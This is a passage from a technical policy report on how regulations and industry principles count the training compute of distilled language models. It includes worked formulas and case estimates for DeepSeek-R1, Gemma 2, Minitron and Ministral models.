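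This was a real exclusion, but its scope is unclear. A model that filters a teacher's answers is curating data, so the exclusion would cover its forward passes. Generating the answers is harder to classify. Collecting text ordinarily means gathering text that already exists, which suggests that the exclusion does not cover a teacher writing new text. A developer could reply that producing a dataset is part of preparing the training data. The exclusion fits logits least well, especially when the teacher scores each batch during training. Even if the exclusion did not apply, G would count only if the operations used to train a model include those performed by another model, a question the preamble does not address.

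The bureau did not mention the teacher's training, and other parts of the rule did little to restrict distillation. The rule placed no new restrictions on access to models through applications or paid programming interfaces. A foreign company could therefore have trained a student on a controlled model's answers without obtaining that model's weights, and the student's weights would have needed a licence only if the student itself met the threshold. The rule's note on foreign-made models that undergo further training listed fine-tuning and quantisation but not distillation.

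Models whose developers had published their weights were exempt. They remained exempt after further training if that training used no more than the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and 25 per cent of a reference amount. The example student's S + G is well below 2 × 10^25, so if it had started from published weights, it would have remained exempt even with all of G counted as further training.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but most of its requirements were not due to apply until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

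### What industry and independent researchers count

The Frontier Model Forum published principles for measuring training compute in May 2024. Its brief does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or distillation. Some of the principles are still relevant, but they support different answers.

The Frontier Model Forum treats several networks as one model only if a developer has trained them together end to end, "at least partially". A chat model and a separately trained safety filter therefore have separate totals. In distillation, the teacher's weights usually stay fixed while the student's change, so by analogy T belongs to the teacher's total and not the student's. The principle gives less guidance on G, because it defines where one model ends and another begins, and G is computation that one model performs to help train another.

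The brief also leaves out discarded versions and branches of a model, because their information is "not explicitly included in the final model". If a company trains five candidate students and releases one, it counts only the compute for that one. The same reasoning would exclude rejected samples, which the brief does not discuss. The European Commission counts them when the data is private. A company might also describe an unreleased teacher as a discarded version, but the student has learned from the teacher's outputs, so the Forum's reason for the exclusion doesn't really apply. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticise the exclusion of discarded branches as a loophole.

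The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If G belongs in the total, a developer can rarely leave it out on this basis. G makes up 83 per cent of the example student's S + G, and it would fall below 5 per cent only if the teacher scored no more than about 1 per cent of the student's tokens. If the teacher scored every token, the teacher would have to be less than about a sixth of the student's size, but teachers are usually larger than their students.

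Epoch AI's published training compute estimates leave out synthetic data generation, so they are closest to a student-only count. Its analysts say existing measures miss the compute used for distillation, synthetic data generation and reward models, although it affects performance. They also note that a strong teacher can increase the capability a student gains from each FLOP of its own training.

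For a distilled model, these estimates are likely to differ from totals calculated under the European guidelines. The European total for the example student would be six times the estimate, and neither figure would be a mistake.

| Text | Status | S | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | in force | counts | not mentioned; arguably counts as computing "for" training | not mentioned |
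| New York RAISE Act, amended | applies from 1 January 2027 | counts | not mentioned; same argument | not mentioned; earlier distillation clause removed |
| New York RAISE Act, original | replaced in March 2026 | counts | not mentioned in the operation count; could matter to the $5 million minimum | not added, but a frontier teacher could make the student a frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | takes effect 1 January 2027 | counts | not mentioned; same argument as in California | not mentioned |
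| Executive Order 14110 | revoked January 2025 | counts | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| California SB 1047 | vetoed September 2024 | counts | not mentioned | not added; lower threshold for fine-tuning a covered model |
| AI Diffusion rule | Commerce Department announced rescission in May 2025 | counts | data collection and curation excluded; generation not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | voluntary | counts, without discarded branches | not mentioned | not mentioned; end-to-end principle suggests it stays with the teacher |
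| Epoch AI estimates | research practice | counts | left out | left out |
| EU guidelines, for comparison | non-binding, but guide enforcement | counts | counts for private synthetic data | need not count |

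## Calculating the data-generation compute

A provider that follows the inference-only rule still has to calculate G. Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines gives a formula for the compute that trains a model but none for a teacher's forward passes. The provider can calculate the compute for those passes with simple arithmetic. This requires no information about the teacher's training, only which models ran, how large they are and how many tokens each one processed.

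### The procedure

1. List every model that ran to produce text or scores for the student's training. The list starts with the teacher and includes any model that graded or filtered its outputs. It also includes the student if the student wrote answers for the teacher to score.
2. For each of these models, count the tokens it read and the tokens it wrote, including those in outputs that the developer discarded.
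3. Multiply each count by 2 and by that model's active parameters. The sum is G.
4. Multiply the student's active parameters by 6 and by the number of tokens it trained on. A token counts again each time the student trains on it.
5. If the student started from existing weights, add the compute that trained them. Steps 4 and 5 together give S, and the total is S + G.

Strictly, G covers only the teacher's passes. Compute for graders' passes, and for a student's passes when it writes its own practice answers, is calculated the same way, so it is convenient to add it here. A careful provider will list these passes on separate lines so that anyone who disagrees with including them can subtract them.

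Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. The finished dataset contains only the text that passed the filter, so the token count should come from the logs of the software that ran the teacher. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so each model's count should use its own tokens. The same answer may be 1,000 tokens for the teacher and 1,100 for the student.

### Where the 2 and the 6 come from

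Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass on one token takes about 2N FLOP in a model with N parameters.

A training step includes the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that does two calculations. One computes how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which the procedure needs to carry the correction back to the previous layer. The other computes how the error depends on each parameter, which determines the update. Each takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, as does the forward pass, for a total of about 6. The update happens only once per batch of many thousands of tokens, so its share of the compute is negligible.

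Many developers repeat part of the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, which can raise the actual compute to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The European Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out, so 6 is still the right multiplier for a declared total. The Commission also counts operations the same way at any numerical precision, so running the teacher in an 8-bit floating-point format saves time and electricity but does not reduce G.

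The multiplier for the teacher is 2 whether it writes text or scores existing text. When it writes, it does one forward pass for each new token and reuses stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens instead of processing them again. When it scores, it can process a whole passage at once, which is usually much faster but takes about the same number of operations per token.

### Two ratios

Suppose a teacher with N_T parameters scores each of D tokens once, and a student with N_S parameters trains on each of them once. Then:

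G / S = (2 × N_T × D) / (6 × N_S × D) = N_T / (3 × N_S)

The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the sizes of the two models. The 3 is there because a training step takes three times as much compute per parameter as a forward pass. G therefore exceeds S when the teacher is more than three times as large as the student. S covers only the student's training on those tokens. If the student started from pretrained weights, including the compute for that earlier training makes the ratio smaller.

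The comparison with the teacher's own training works differently. If the teacher trained on D_T tokens and later generates D_G tokens, then:

G / T = (2 × N_T × D_G) / (6 × N_T × D_T) = D_G / (3 × D_T)

The teacher's size cancels out when comparing G with T, because a larger teacher needs proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The example teacher trained on 30 trillion tokens, so it would have to generate 90 trillion before G equalled T. The same formula applies to tokens that a teacher only scores, so the example student's 10 trillion tokens give a G that is one-ninth of T. Developers rarely have a teacher process three times as many tokens as it trained on for one student, so adding T usually increases a total far more than adding G does.

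Filtering and repeated training change both ratios. Let D be the number of tokens in the finished dataset, k the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps, and E the number of epochs, meaning complete passes the student makes through the dataset. The teacher has to generate D / k tokens, and the student trains on E × D, so:

G / S = N_T / (3 × N_S × k × E)

G / T = D / (3 × k × D_T)

Keeping one token in ten multiplies G by ten. Training for three epochs cuts G / S to a third but doesn't change G / T, because the student uses the same teacher output three times.

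The value of k should be the share of tokens kept, which can differ from the share of samples kept. If a developer keeps half the answers but the rejected ones are three times as long, k is 1/4, and using 1/2 would underestimate G by a factor of two.

For logits, E belongs in the formula only if the developer stores the teacher's scores and reuses them. If the teacher rescores the text every epoch, G grows in proportion to S, and the ratio is again N_T / (3 × N_S).

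### Choices that change the result

The guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error, so small terms matter little on their own, but some of the choices below can change G by much more than that.

It is better to include prompt tokens in the data-generation compute, even though the student learns only from the answers. The guidelines count the forward passes "used to generate the data", and the teacher has to process a prompt before it can generate an answer. This processing takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Including prompts makes almost no difference for a short mathematics problem with a long solution, but for a 20,000-token document with a 500-token summary, they account for 98 per cent of the tokens.

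Sampling several answers to one prompt complicates the count, because software can process the prompt once and reuse the stored result for all the answers. If the teacher writes 16 summaries of that document, it processes 28,000 tokens with reuse and 328,000 without. The provider should count the compute its system actually used, so it has to know whether the software was set up to reuse the result.

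**Long-context attention.** The figure of 2N leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons use no parameters, and they take more compute as the text grows. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, each token in a text of length L is compared with L / 2 others on average. This takes about 2 × L × d FLOP per layer, where d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. The layer's roughly 12 × d² parameters take 24 × d² FLOP per token, so the comparisons increase this compute by a fraction of about L / (12 × d).

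For a model with a width of 8,192, attention adds 5 per cent to the compute for a text of 5,000 tokens, a third for one of 32,768 and about 100 per cent for one of 100,000. A provider can reasonably ignore attention for short answers but should include it if the teacher writes very long chains of reasoning.

The European Commission's test for when attention is negligible, given in a footnote in Annex A.2, is not much help. Under this test, the simple formula is safe for any model with far more parameters than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. Attention would then be negligible even for a model with a few million parameters and a context of a million tokens. The derivation above suggests that the comparison should be with the model's width, which the footnote seems to have replaced with the number of parameters.

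Busbridge and colleagues were interested in small models with long contexts, so for their experiments they replaced 2N with 2N × (1 + c₁ × N^(−1/3) + c₂ × N^(−2/3)), where c₁ and c₂ are constants for a given family of model shapes and context length. Both corrections shrink as the model grows, so 2N tends to understate a small student's compute by a larger fraction than a large teacher's.

**Stored and truncated logits.** Running the teacher at every training step is slow, so developers often compute its scores in advance. *FastDraft* (2024), which describes a method for training small helper models, notes that a full set of scores can quickly exceed several terabytes, because each token needs a score for every vocabulary entry, usually more than 30,000. Keeping only the most significant scores for each token made storage manageable and cut fine-tuning time by a factor of six to nine, with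 no noticeable loss of quality. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) also keeps only the highest teacher scores, to reduce storage and data transfer.

Neither practice reduces the FLOP of the teacher's pass, because the pass produces scores for the whole vocabulary either way. Storing scores reduces G only if it avoids repeating a teacher pass, for example in a second epoch. Fine-tuning in *FastDraft* took less time, but the teacher had already run its passes. A provider that measured only the fine-tuning run would therefore omit G entirely.

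**Mixture-of-experts teachers.** The European Commission gives its formula of 6 × parameters × tokens for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and it defines "parameters" as the total number. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its compute depends on that smaller number. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the model of that name has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token. Using the total would make G about 18 times too large.

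**Speculative decoding.** The helper models in *FastDraft* are draft models, which help a larger model generate text faster. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those it accepts. This saves time but adds operations, because the large model also processes the tokens it rejects. Suppose the large model is the teacher, and in each round the draft model proposes four tokens and the teacher accepts three on average, then adds one of its own. The teacher processes five tokens to produce four, so its compute rises by a quarter, and the draft model's own passes add to the total.

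A provider could reasonably leave out the extra operations. In the standard version of the technique, the text has the same statistical distribution as text the teacher would have written alone, so the extra operations speed up generation without adding capability. They resemble the recomputation that the European Commission exempts. The argument for including them is that paragraph 120 of the guidelines covers the forward passes used to generate data and does not distinguish efficient passes from wasteful ones. Counting one teacher pass per output token is simpler, and the error will usually fall within the 30 per cent margin unless the teacher rejects most proposals. The provider should state which convention it used, because a count based on hardware records will include the extra operations.

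**Judges and filters.** A model that grades answers has to read them, and often also reads a reference answer and writes an explanation. If it is as large as the teacher and reads every answer once, it roughly doubles G. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of small open models, describes a reward model an order of magnitude larger than the model it helps to train. If "an order of magnitude" means ten times, for a student with N parameters, each token takes 2N FLOP to write, 20N to grade and 6N to train on, so grading accounts for about 70 per cent of the compute.

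It is better to count the compute used by graders, because a large grader may use more than the training itself. The argument for leaving graders out is that they select data without creating any. Developers also filter web text before ordinary pre-training, and the standard formula of 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't include those filters, but a small filter uses little compute. Rule-based checks don't need a model. DeepSeek checked many answers this way, by comparing them with a known result or running code against test cases.

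In **on-policy scoring**, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores them, so every token requires compute for generation, scoring and training. For the 8-billion-parameter student and 32-billion-parameter teacher that Thinking Machines used, generation takes 16 billion FLOP per token, scoring 64 billion and training 48 billion. The ratio of the teacher's compute to training compute is N_T / (3 × N_S), as it is for a fixed corpus, and the student's generation adds compute equal to a third of training.

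Leaving out the student's writing would lower this total by an eighth. If the student trains on everything it writes, the omission can't exceed a quarter, since writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter and writing and training together take at least 8. The omission becomes serious only if the developer discards many of the student's answers. Even so, the compute needed for the student's writing affects how developers design their pipelines. The pipeline in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), which shrinks the student in repeated rounds, uses only fixed text, partly because on-policy generation would substantially increase the compute for each step.

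### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on text from its R1 pipeline. They range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and each started from an existing Qwen or Llama model. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the dataset at 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, which comes to 4.3 billion tokens.

Average sample length varies widely by subject. Mathematics and code make up three-quarters of the samples but 92 per cent of the tokens, while general questions make up 22 per cent of the samples and only 6 per cent of the tokens. An estimate of G based on 800,000 samples of 1,000 tokens each, a typical length for a chat answer, would be too small by a factor of five.

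About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning problems, which an intermediate version of R1 answered. Many of the others came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, including some from a dataset that DeepSeek had already built for it. Both models have 37 billion active parameters, so the same multiplier works for all of them. Treating every token as newly generated by the teacher errs on the high side, but it keeps the calculation simple:

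G = 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9) = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This estimate leaves out the responses that DeepSeek discarded. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only correct ones, but it did not report how many it sampled. In its reinforcement learning, it sampled 16 outputs per question. If it also sampled 16 responses per prompt here, all of equal length, and kept one, G would be 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek also used V3 to judge some of the answers, which could add up to roughly the same amount of compute again if V3 read every answer.

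The smallest student shows how little this matters to the total. DeepSeek trained it for two to three epochs. With three, the fine-tuning took:

6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (3 × 4.3 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

G is between 2.7 and 43 times as large as that. But S also includes the pre-training of the student's starting weights, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A worked example in the European Commission's annex can serve as a substitute for that pre-training. It describes an unnamed language model with 1.54 billion parameters that was trained on 18 trillion tokens, using 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP. G is 0.2 per cent of that figure if DeepSeek discarded no responses and 3 per cent if it kept one in 16.

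DeepSeek's records support the conclusion. It used about 5,000 H800 GPU hours to create the data. Even at 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the chip's theoretical peak, that would be 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 11 per cent of the stand-in's pre-training compute. The share is smaller for a larger student. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens would have used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP before DeepSeek began to fine-tune it.

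G is also tiny compared with T. If the teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, the second ratio is 4.3 × 10^9 / (3 × 1.5 × 10^13), or about one part in 10,000. Even if the teacher had trained on only 1 trillion tokens, G would be 0.14 per cent of T before allowing for discarded answers. For these models, the inference-only rule and the student-only count therefore give nearly the same total, and reconstructing G makes no practical difference to whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

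### Gemma 2

The same procedure gives a very different result when a teacher's scores are the training target throughout pre-training. Google DeepMind trained the 9-billion-parameter model of the Gemma 2 family in this way on 8 trillion tokens. *Gemma 2* describes the target as distillation from a 27B model to a 9B one. It also gives exact sizes: 9.24 billion parameters for the student and 27.2 billion for the 27B model that Google DeepMind released alongside it. If the teacher had the same size as that model, then:

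S = 6 × (9.24 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

G = 2 × (2.72 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The two are almost equal because the teacher is almost exactly three times as large as the student. (These parameter counts include the embeddings, a table of values for each token in the vocabulary. They belong in the count because the Gemma models use the same table to calculate their output scores.)

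Including attention changes G / S only a little. The 9B model has 42 layers and the 27B model has 46, and in half of each model's layers a token can attend to at most 4,096 others. If every training text filled the 8,192-token context, attention would add about 13 per cent to the student's compute and 5 per cent to the teacher's, and G / S would fall from 0.98 to 0.91.

The released 27B model trained on 13 trillion tokens, so if it was the teacher, T is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. G is about a fifth of that, which matches the second ratio, 8 / (3 × 13).

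The family's smallest model has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on a teacher's scores for 2 trillion tokens. *Gemma 2* does not give the teacher's size. With a 27B teacher, G would be 3.5 times S. With a 7B teacher, the size Google DeepMind used in smaller tests, G would be slightly less than S.

| Student | S | G | G as a share of S + G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B, nothing discarded | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 0.2% | 3.3 × 10^24 (assumed 15 trillion tokens) |
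| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B, one response in 16 kept | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^21 | 3% | same |
| Gemma 2 9B, 27B teacher | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 50% | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if the teacher was 27B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 78% | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if the teacher was 7B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 47% | unknown |

For the smallest Gemma model, S alone is below the European Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. If G also counted toward that criterion, whether the model met it would depend on the teacher's size, which is unknown. The total would be 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP with the larger teacher and 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP with the smaller one.

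G is large for these models because Google DeepMind trained them on more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens for their size, and the teacher had to score every token. DeepSeek's students were also pre-trained on trillions of tokens, but R1 and V3 supplied only the last few billion tokens of their training data.

The Gemma figures cover only pre-training. Google DeepMind then fine-tuned the models on answers mostly from a larger teacher, ran on-policy distillation, applied reinforcement learning with the large reward model, and averaged the weights from several runs. A full declaration would need token counts for each of these stages, and under the guidelines it would include every run whose weights were averaged. DeepSeek's figures suggest that such stages can use little compute compared with pre-training, though this is less certain when the reward model is ten times the student's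 size.

### Measured energy

*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* reports teachers' measured energy use in kilowatt-hours, rather than their compute in FLOP. Its experiments ran on a single H100, with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all from the OLMo-2 family. The students learned from the original answers in a dataset, from the teacher's 100 highest scores for each token, or from answers that the teacher wrote. Training stopped when a student's results on held-out data no longer improved.

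| Energy (kWh) | 1B student | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on original answers, no teacher | 6.30 | 18.45 | 33.15 |
| Teacher computes and stores scores | 11.00 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Student trains on scores | 5.20 | 16.35 | 30.05 |
| Teacher writes answers | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.60 |
| Student trains on those answers | 5.35 | 16.60 | 28.65 |

The teacher's energy is the same in every column because all the students used the same stored outputs. It is about twice the training energy of the smallest student and a little over a third of that of the largest. This agrees with the first ratio, which also predicts that G matters most when the student is small. Students trained with a teacher also used slightly less training energy because they reached the stopping point sooner, but for a single student this saving was much smaller than the teacher's energy.

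These figures do not convert directly into G and S. For one pass over the same tokens, the teacher-to-student FLOP ratio would be 32 / (3 × 1), or about 10.7, for the smallest student and 0.82 for the largest. The corresponding energy ratios for stored scores are 2.1 and 0.37. Repeated epochs could explain part of the difference, since the teacher ran once and the student could reuse its scores.

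Small models also seem to use more energy per operation. Going from 1 to 13 billion parameters multiplies the FLOP per token by 13, but the energy needed to run the model rose only about fivefold, from 0.27 to 1.44 joules per token, probably because a small model leaves more of the chip idle. Estimates of G / S based on the electricity use of a large teacher and a very small student would therefore tend to be too low.

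Within one model, energy use tracks the number of operations more closely. The full pipeline without a teacher used 0.84, 2.34 and 4.15 joules per token for the three students, 2.9 to 3.4 times as much as running them. This is close to the ratio of operations, since a training step takes three times as many as a forward pass, although the pipeline figures also include small amounts of energy for preparing data and testing the students.

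Raising the answer limit from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 tokens increased the energy used for generation disproportionately. But a FLOP count would rise almost in proportion to the number of tokens, because attention is still a small share of the compute at those lengths. Reducing the number of prompts lowered the energy more predictably.

The measurements also show how many students must be trained before the energy saved by their faster training equals the energy the teacher used. This break-even point is the teacher's energy divided by the saving per student. When the teacher supplies scores, it is about 10 students with 1 billion parameters, 5 or 6 with 7 billion, and 4 with 13 billion. When the teacher writes answers, the figures are about 11, 6, and between 2 and 3. All of them come from one chip and one model family, and the study recommends recalculating them for other equipment. A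 developer can use this calculation to plan its electricity bill, but not to reduce the compute total it declares.

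## Pipelines where a change of form changes the total

S and G are calculated the same way in every pipeline, but under the European guidelines the compute a provider must include depends on how the teacher's knowledge reaches the student. The table compares four pairs of pipelines built on the example teacher, which has 300 billion parameters and took 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The two students in each pair could have similar abilities, but their totals differ by a factor of 1.5 to 11.

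| Student | Route | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | fresh weights, teacher's logits on 10 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^24 | no |
| 20 billion | cut from the teacher, repaired on 100 billion tokens | 5.4 × 10^25 | yes |
| 20 billion | trained partly on the teacher's text, kept private | 1.3 × 10^25 | yes |
| 20 billion | same text, made public | 1.2 × 10^24 | no |
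| 5 billion | teacher's logits on 10 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | no |
| 5 billion | logits from the 20-billion student instead | 7 × 10^23 | no |
| 20 billion | more reinforcement learning, final weights kept | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes |
| 20 billion | same reinforcement learning, results distilled into earlier weights | 7.2 × 10^24 | no, on a literal reading |

### Cut from the teacher or trained from fresh weights

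A developer can make a small model by pruning a large one, which means deleting the parts that matter least. To find those parts, the developer runs a small sample of text through the model and measures how strongly each layer or neuron responds. The developer then uses logit distillation, with the original model as the teacher, to restore the pruned model's lost performance.

Suppose the developer prunes the example teacher to 20 billion parameters and repairs it on 100 billion tokens:

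Repair training = 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

G = 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a hundredth of the compute needed to distil the same-sized student from fresh weights. But the student reuses the teacher's weights, so all of T counts toward its total, which is 7.5 times as large.

The provider can't use the exemption for parent models here, because providers could then avoid the rule on reused weights by adding a short round of distillation. DLA Piper's view that the original model's compute counts is wrong for distilled models in general but right for this student.

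A provider could also argue for counting only the share of T that went into the surviving weights. That share, a fifteenth of T, is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the pruned student well below the threshold. The guidelines do not provide for such a split, and it would be hard to defend, because the teacher's weights were trained together and each update depended on all of them.

NVIDIA's Minitron models show why T should count. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, pruned Nemotron-4, a 15.6-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens, to about 8 and 4 billion parameters. They retrained each version on 94 billion tokens. For the larger one, with 8.3 billion parameters:

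T = 6 × (1.56 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Repair training = 6 × (8.3 × 10^9) × (9.4 × 10^10) = 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP

G = 2 × (1.56 × 10^10) × (9.4 × 10^10) = 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP

The teacher's training makes up 99 per cent of the total. Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model of similar size trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 25 times the new compute in the pruned model. Counting only new compute would wrongly rank the pruned model below Nemotron-3. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the pruned model scored 63.8, Nemotron-3 scored 54.7 and the teacher scored 66.6.

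Muralidharan and colleagues also compared pruned models with one that started from random weights, retraining each on about 1.8 billion tokens. The best pruned model reached a prediction error of 2.05 on held-out text, compared with 3.95 for the randomly initialized model. This shows that the surviving weights carry much of what the teacher's training produced, but the retraining was too short to show whether a fresh student would still be behind after trillions of tokens.

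But the count includes the same T no matter how much of the teacher's ability survives. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applies the method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and produces two models of about 4 billion parameters, one with narrower layers and one with fewer layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model with fewer layers kept only 49 per cent of the original's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 34 per cent on a test of short Python programs. Other pruned models may keep more. The total for this one would still include all of the original's training, at least 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP if Llama 3.1 8B trained on as many tokens as the 15 trillion or more reported for Llama 3.

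There is therefore a good reason to count T for a pruned student, but the size of the gap between the two routes is an unintended result of how the guidelines are written. They count all of T if the student reuses some weights and none of it if the student learned only from outputs, and they don't allow a partial count.

The result also depends on who prunes the model. NVIDIA's repair of the Llama model took about half a per cent of the original's training compute, far below the one-third criterion for downstream modifiers, so NVIDIA would not normally need a total for it. If Meta had pruned the model itself, the pruned version would probably have counted as part of Meta's original model.

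Which rule applies depends on how the student's weights were initialized, and the word "distilled" in a model's documentation does not specify that. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish-language model, states that the student starts with "the surviving weights from the teacher". If the documentation doesn't describe the initialization, the token count is a strong hint. A capable 8-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than 100 billion tokens almost certainly did not start from random weights.

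### The same dataset, private or public

Suppose the example student trains on 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote, without logits. A strict filter keeps one token in twenty, so the teacher has to write 20 trillion:

S = 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

G = 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the provider keeps the dataset private, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the law presumes that the student poses systemic risk. If the provider puts the dataset online, it doesn't have to count G, and the total for the same student falls to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

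Publishing the 1 trillion tokens that passed the filter may be enough for the exemption. A regulator could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the other 19 trillion, which would remain private. But the guidelines count discarded samples as part of the compute behind a private training set, and this student's training set is public.

The European Commission made the exemption because the origin of public data may be unknowable. That reason doesn't apply to a provider that generated the text itself and has the logs. For a provider's own dataset, the elevenfold difference is an unintended result of how the exemption was drafted.

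Casper and colleagues propose a narrower exemption that would mostly prevent this. They would leave out the compute behind open resources that a developer gets free from others, because that compute is often impossible to determine. Anyone can also use these resources, so they provide a base level of capability that takes no effort to reach. But regulators may wish to count the compute behind resources that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began developing the new model. Otherwise, a developer could openly release a half-finished model and then leave out the compute used to train it.

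In the example, this exception would bring the total back to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the provider released the dataset shortly before starting work on the student. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so the provider couldn't avoid the exception by having a partner publish the data.

The six-month limit is a compromise. After seven months, the provider still knows exactly how much compute it used, so the problem of unknown origins doesn't arise. The other reason does get stronger with time, because more developers have had a chance to use the data.

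Casper and colleagues would also exempt model weights that a developer downloads for free, but the guidelines count the compute behind reused weights even if they are public. The guidelines are more consistent here than they look, because a developer knows which weights it loaded, even if it has to estimate the compute that trained them, but may not know which model wrote a web page.

To tell which case applies, a reader of the documentation needs to know who generated the dataset, where it is available and when it became public. Under Casper and colleagues' proposal, the date development began would also matter.

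### A student that becomes the next teacher

Suppose the 20-billion-parameter student goes on to teach a second student with 5 billion parameters, supplying logits for 10 trillion tokens:

S = 6 × (5 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

G = 2 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

The second student's total is 7 × 10^23 FLOP. This excludes the first student's 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the original teacher's 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, because that compute went to training parent models. Including it would bring the total to more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

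If the original teacher had taught the small student directly, G would have been 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total 6.3 × 10^24, nine times as large. If the provider has to train the middle model first, the chain takes 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for both students, more than the 6.3 × 10^24 for direct distillation. The extra step still lowers the declared figure, because G depends only on the size of the last teacher.

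There is a reason to leave out the middle model's training if the provider sells that model or would have trained it anyway, but not if the provider built it only to pass knowledge to the smaller student. The exemption in the guidelines treats both cases alike. This looks accidental, since the guidelines don't mention chains of models.

A chain that reuses weights at each step has the opposite effect. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters and trained the result on the larger model's logits. It then pruned and trained that model in the same way to reach 8 billion parameters, and again to reach 3 billion. Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher at every size, so each step adds the compute used to repair the pruned model and run the teacher to the compute behind the weights.

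Mistral reports between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens for these models. If each step used 1 trillion tokens, the compute added to the original model's total would be about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the 14-billion-parameter version, 2.3 × 10^23 for the 8-billion version and 2.9 × 10^23 for the 3-billion version. These figures leave out a separate stage for longer texts and all fine-tuning. The smallest model would therefore have the largest total, despite scoring 70.7 on MMLU against 79.4 for the 14-billion version. Each figure correctly adds up the training that its weights went through, even though the resulting order is odd.

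The same models show how one student can fall under both rules. Mistral fine-tuned the instruction-following versions with logits from a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3. Both teachers' passes count. Mistral Small 3.1's training also counts because the students reuse its weights, but Mistral Medium 3's does not because they learned only from its logits.

*Ministral 3* presents its pipeline as an algorithm that shows which model each step starts from and which model teaches it. If a report names only the immediate teacher, readers can't tell whether there is a chain. They also need to know how that teacher was made, and whether its developer released it or used it only to train other models.

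### A teacher that is an earlier version of the student

Providers often train a model on answers that a version of the same model generated. Suppose the provider of the example student adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the passes that generate practice answers. If the provider keeps the resulting weights, the total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

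The provider could instead use the improved version to generate 10 billion tokens of answers. It could then return to the weights it saved before the reinforcement learning and train them on those answers. Generating the answers takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The final model never uses the improved version's weights, so a provider could treat the reinforcement learning as the training of a parent model and declare 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

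The guidelines give this reading some support, because their exemption also covers a parent that is the same model as the student. But that extension is probably meant to prevent double counting, and the reinforcement learning in this example isn't counted anywhere else in the total.

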